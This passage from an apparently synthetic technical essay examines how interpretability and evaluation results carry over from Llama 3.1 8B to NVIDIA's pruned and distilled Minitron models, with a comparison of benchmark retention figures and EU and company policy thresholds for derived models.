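The parameter counts exclude embeddings. Removing only attention heads kept accuracy at 99.9% or higher on all three tasks but cut parameters by only about 30%.

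The extracted models lack most of the heads that earlier researchers had identified as part of each circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that some of those heads contribute little, and that a constant can replace others. Both explanations are reasonable, but they mean the extracted model may work differently from the full one, so an inspector shouldn't use it to explain GPT-2. This problem disappears if the developer deploys the extracted model, because the inspector is then examining the model people will use.

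García-Carrasco and colleagues call the extracted models more interpretable, but their evidence is that the models are smaller and contain few heads outside the known circuits. They don't test whether people understand these models better. The 100% accuracy figures also cover only prompts like those used for the extraction, and a constant that works for one kind of prompt may fail on another.

### Testing whether inspection became easier

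| Choice | Main cost | Evidence of a gain | What is still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with sparse weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Fewer edges, more describable weights, some correct predictions | Larger models and complex tasks |
| Bridging to a sparse model | Training a second model | Two changes carried over to the dense model | Whether both models calculate answers in the same way |
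| Interpretability score in a search | Lower accuracy at high scores | Better detection of wrong labels | Whether people understand the networks better |
| Circuit distillation | Finding and matching the heads | Student heads closer to the teacher's | Whether the teacher's explanation predicts the student's errors |
| Ordinary pruning | Possible loss of accuracy | More modular weights | Whether the modules have separate jobs |
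| Extracting one task | Other abilities | Far fewer parts | Whether people can explain what remains |

A direct test of whether a model is easier to inspect would compare two models with similar accuracy, one ordinary and one built for inspection. People who built neither would get the same amount of time with each model to explain how it does a task. They would then predict its answers to new inputs chosen by someone else, including some that the model gets wrong. A second group would predict answers to the same inputs after seeing only the model's past answers, to show how much looking inside the model adds.

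The test should also account for cost. If a sparse model takes 100 times the compute of an ordinary one, the developer could have spent some of the extra money on inspecting the ordinary model for longer. The sparse model is a better choice only if its inspectors still predict more accurately than inspectors who get that extra time with the ordinary model.

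## Deciding which evidence carries over from the parent

People have usually tested a parent model far more thoroughly than the models derived from it, so an inspector has to decide which of the parent's results still apply. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B is a useful case because NVIDIA documented how it made the model, and independent groups have since tested its behaviour and internals. It comes in two versions of equal size. Depth has half of the parent's layers, while Width keeps every layer but makes each one narrower. The tests of internals used Depth.

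### How NVIDIA made Minitron

*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan et al., 2024) describes how NVIDIA pruned and distilled Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a base model not trained to follow instructions. NVIDIA had found that a teacher model is less effective on unfamiliar data, and it didn't have Meta's training data. So it first trained Llama on about 100 billion tokens of its own text, a step it calls teacher correction. It then removed 16 of the 32 layers and distilled the corrected model into the remaining layers, using 94 billion tokens.

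A single benchmark, WinoGrande, determined which layers to remove. Removing the 16 layers that individually ranked least important left accuracy at 50%, the chance level, while removing layers 16 to 31 as a block left it at 59.5%. The finished model's WinoGrande score is therefore weak evidence of how well it kept its other abilities.

The layer numbers are also ambiguous. If NVIDIA counted from 0, it removed the second half of the network, as von Rad and colleagues say. If it counted from 1, it kept the parent's last layer. An inspector who wants to reuse an explanation of a particular layer can tell which numbering NVIDIA used by checking whether the weights of Minitron's last layer are closer to those of the parent's 16th layer or its 32nd.

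Minitron's distillation loss covered only the output probabilities. NVIDIA's earlier paper, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), recommends also matching internal activations when pruning removes many layers. Omitting that step may have reduced Minitron's accuracy.

NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth-Base* model card describes the model as ready for commercial use. The card lists seven scores, including 58.7 on MMLU, 16.8 on GSM8K and 30.7 on MBPP, a test of short Python programs. It gives no scores for the parent, so readers can't see that GSM8K fell from 48.6 to 16.8. It warns of toxic and biased output but includes no safety results.

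The card also contains two apparent errors. It gives the model 32 layers, while the technical report gives 16. It labels five scores as zero-shot (no worked examples in the prompt), but the technical report lists the same scores with 3 to 25 examples. An inspector should check a card against the model's configuration file and technical report before relying on it.

### Which Llama is the parent?

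In the UniComp comparison, Minitron-Depth retained 92.25% of its parent's performance on knowledge, 46.96% on reasoning and 49.42% on following instructions. These percentages depend on which Llama model supplied the parent's scores, so they may not accurately measure the loss from compression.

Von Rad and colleagues used instruction-tuned models unless they stated otherwise, and their Llama scored 76.8% on GSM8K, far above the base model's 48.6%. NVIDIA released the base weights of Minitron, the student, so the study probably compared a base student with an instruction-tuned parent, although it doesn't identify the exact checkpoint. The 28-point gap between the two Llama scores shows how much the choice of parent checkpoint can affect the comparison.

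| Source | Minitron-Depth | Llama 3.1 8B | Scores | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sreenivas and colleagues | Base | Base | 16.8 and 48.6 | 35% |
| von Rad and colleagues | Probably base | Instruction-tuned | 30.0 and 76.8 | 39% |
| Sreenivas and colleagues | Tuned by NVIDIA | Tuned by Meta | 71.1 and 83.8 | 85% |

The first row is the best measure of what pruning and distillation did, and it confirms a severe loss of reasoning. The last row matters more to someone who will use a tuned model. It shows that further training can restore much of the lost performance on school maths. But NVIDIA's tuning began with maths and code, so the 85% may not hold for other kinds of reasoning. On HumanEval, a programming test, the tuned Minitron kept only 59% of the tuned Llama's score. A fair comparison would tune the base Llama and Minitron the same way and test both.

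Minitron-Width is a useful control because it had the same parent and the same amount of distillation, and von Rad and colleagues probably tested its base version too.

| | Llama | Minitron-Depth | Minitron-Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 28.3 | 14.0 | 12.7 |
| Refuses misuse | 87.0 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Privacy awareness | 76.1 | 32.6 | 34.6 |

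The two students differ by 22 points on GSM8K, so how NVIDIA pruned the model clearly affects reasoning. On the other three tests they score almost the same, and both are far below Llama, as we would expect if the low scores came mainly from a lack of instruction tuning. The base Llama that NVIDIA pruned was never trained to refuse the way the instruction-tuned Llama was, so pruning could not have removed that behavior from Minitron.

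Minitron-Depth kept its parent's English knowledge fairly well, but the 99% retention in UniComp depends on an unusually low score for the parent. UniComp reports MMLU scores of 60.9 for Minitron-Depth and 61.4 for the parent. NVIDIA's own comparison of the base models gives 58.7 and 65.3, a retention of 90%, which falls to 84% after subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores.

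### Why removing layers hurts reasoning

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from three models, including the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The models mostly kept their ability to summarise news articles, but removing certain layers made their scores on maths and code collapse.

A test of whether the models could still do arithmetic used 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of each answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama lowered accuracy sharply, so the damage affects the calculation itself as well as the writing of long solutions. NVIDIA's cut starts in the middle of the same network and may have removed layers that Llama uses for arithmetic.

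von Rad and colleagues blame the smaller number of layers rather than the position of the missing ones. Their evidence is the light-pruning experiment described earlier, which removed weights but no layers, so it can't separate the two explanations. The single-layer results are better evidence, and they show that position matters a great deal. But they only show which layers the parent needs. Distillation could teach the remaining layers to do the same work.

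Shrestha and colleagues tested how much a pruned Llama can recover by training all its weights on the original model's solutions to GSM8K training problems. Its test score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, while the original scored 79.3%. They also fine-tuned Minitron-Depth on a general set of instructions, and it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. They report that it retained 49.2% of its parent's score, which implies a parent score of about 48.6%, the same as NVIDIA's figure for the base Llama. Retention would be only 30% if measured against the instruction-tuned Llama's 79.3%.

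Shrestha and colleagues take these results as a sign that 94 billion tokens of distillation didn't restore reasoning, but they call the Minitron evidence only suggestive. NVIDIA's 71.1% after its own tuning is a good reason for caution, because it shows that Minitron can do far better on these problems than it did after light fine-tuning. However, they also report that Minitron had trouble with simple arithmetic that required no written solution, so an arithmetic test would still be useful even if the model scored well on GSM8K after tuning.

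### High alignment and greater fragility

Haskins and Adams compared base Minitron-Depth with base Llama, so their parent differs from UniComp's, though the student was probably the same. On number series, the alignment score, which measures how similar matched components are in activations and influence, was 0.978. Yet disabling a component reduced the logit gap by an average of 2.20% in Minitron and 0.84% in Llama.

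As with DistilGPT2, much of that difference follows from the number of components. Llama has 1,056 heads and MLPs in total, and Minitron has 528. If Minitron had spread the same dependence over half as many components, its average loss would have been 1.68%. Doubling the 95% confidence interval for Llama's loss gives a range of 1.19% to 2.31%, which overlaps Minitron's interval of 1.58% to 2.93%. So the averages alone don't show that Minitron is more fragile than its size would suggest.

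In both models, disabling either of the first two MLPs on its own destroyed performance completely. Disabling any other component in Llama reduced performance by less than 20%, but disabling any one of six components in Minitron's last three layers reduced it by between 35% and 81%. An inspector who relied on the parent's results would not expect any of these six to matter so much.

The alignment score hardly registers them because it averages over all of Llama's components. Suppose one of Llama's heads has no influence, and its match in Minitron is the late head whose removal costs 74% of the gap. The mismatch lowers the score by at most

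$$\frac{0.74}{1056} \approx 0.0007.$$

If each of the six late components had one such match, the total effect would be about 0.003. A model can therefore depend heavily on a few new components and still score 0.98.

The score has other weaknesses as a measure of this pair. It ranged from 0.905 to 0.966 when Haskins and Adams varied the calculation on 100 examples. Minitron also began with half of Llama's layers, so many components should have been similar before distillation. Calculating the score right after pruning would show how much of the similarity was inherited.

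The internal results can be right even though Minitron does badly on reasoning tests, because continuing "1, 2, 3, 4" requires only one token, while solving a word problem requires many correct steps in a row. Minitron had a slightly larger logit gap than Llama on the number task (4.87 against 4.18). An alignment score for number series is no evidence about multiplication or planning a solution.

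As with DistilGPT2 on number words, the alignment score can be high even when a model does worse than its parent on the task being scored. On 200 factual questions from SimpleQA, alignment was 0.981, but Minitron's logit gap was 2.53, compared with 3.24 for Llama.

### A decision for each claim

The parent's evaluation contains many separate claims, and they don't all survive equally well.

| Claim about Llama 3.1 8B | What to do for Minitron-Depth | Main reason |
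|---|---|---|
| It knows many facts in English | Keep as a rough guide | MMLU fell from 65.3 to 58.7 between base models |
| It knows them in other languages | Repeat | Much larger losses in some languages |
| It can solve maths problems and write code | Repeat after the last round of tuning | GSM8K retention ranges from 35% to 85% |
| It follows instructions, refuses misuse and protects private data | Discard and test from scratch | These results describe the instruction-tuned Llama, which NVIDIA did not prune |
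| A known circuit carries out a task | Repeat the ablations | Six late components became important on number series |
| Its SAE features have known meanings | Test before reuse | The activations have the same width, but distillation could change every weight |
| It lacks a dangerous ability | Keep provisionally, and repeat after tuning | New training data can add abilities |
| It has no hidden trait or goal | Leave open | No test can establish this for either model |

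Knowledge in other languages needs its own row because an English score doesn't show how much of it was lost. On the multilingual MMLU test that von Rad and colleagues used, Minitron-Depth fell from 69.8 to 65.8 in English, from 60.5 to 47.5 in German, and from 53.0 to 33.5 in Arabic. Guessing would score 25. The difference between a base and an instruction-tuned model may account for part of the drop, but it doesn't easily explain why the Arabic score fell so much more than the English one. NVIDIA's distillation data may have contained too little Arabic, which an inspector could check by asking for the proportion of each language.

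Evidence that the parent can't do something usually carries over more reliably than evidence that it can, since pruning tends to remove abilities. But a derived model can sometimes exceed its parent. On a test of function calling, in which a model has to call outside software correctly, Minitron-Depth scored 55.9 after NVIDIA's tuning, while Meta's tuned Llama scored 44.3. An inspector who assumed that the smaller model couldn't do better would have missed an improvement that matters for autonomous agents.

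Ablations and patching can show whether Minitron does a particular task in the same way as Llama, but no current method can show this for everything the model does. The tests above also leave open whether relying on a few late components makes Minitron fail more often in ordinary use, though the patching test proposed earlier for students in general could help answer this.

The third question is whether Minitron inherited an unwanted trait that nobody has looked for, either from the weights it kept or from its teacher.

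### What the rules count as a new model

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models set an indicative threshold for when someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider, with a provider's legal duties. The modification must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

We can estimate where Minitron falls. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two. Llama has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, while Minitron has 4.5 billion. Counting the teacher correction, the student's training and the teacher's predictions during distillation, NVIDIA used about

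$$\frac{4.8\times10^{21} + 2.5\times10^{21} + 1.5\times10^{21}}{7.2\times10^{23}} \approx 1.2\%$$

of the original computation. It would have needed about 27 times as much to reach a third. (Minitron is only an illustration, since NVIDIA trained it in 2024, before these duties applied.)

The threshold therefore doesn't reflect how much the model changed in this case. NVIDIA removed half of the layers, and the base model's GSM8K score fell by about two-thirds, but the work took a small fraction of the computation that would make NVIDIA a provider. Removing the layers without repair would have done more damage and used almost no computation. Crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily lead to new safety tests either. The EU's AI Act requires systemic-risk evaluations only from providers of the most capable models, which it presumes are those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Training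 Llama 3.1 8B took less than a tenth of that.

Companies have mostly designed their frameworks to detect increases in dangerous abilities. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. One criterion was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computation with improvements in training methods. Another was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applied to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards didn't cover. Companies revise these policies often, so an inspector needs the version in force when the model came out.

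Looking for increases makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse, because a model that has got worse at maths and code is unlikely to be more dangerous in that way. But such a policy can miss weaker refusals, careless handling of private data and poor performance in Arabic, all of which can harm ordinary users. It would also miss a developer's mistaken belief that a base model had inherited the safety training of its instruction-tuned relative.

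A trigger based on behaviour would fit derived models better. The developer could run a short, fixed set of tests, including harmful requests and prompts in several languages, on both the parent and the derived model, and count how many results differ. If the results differed much more often than they do between repeated runs of the same model, the developer would have to repeat the full evaluation, however little computation the change took.
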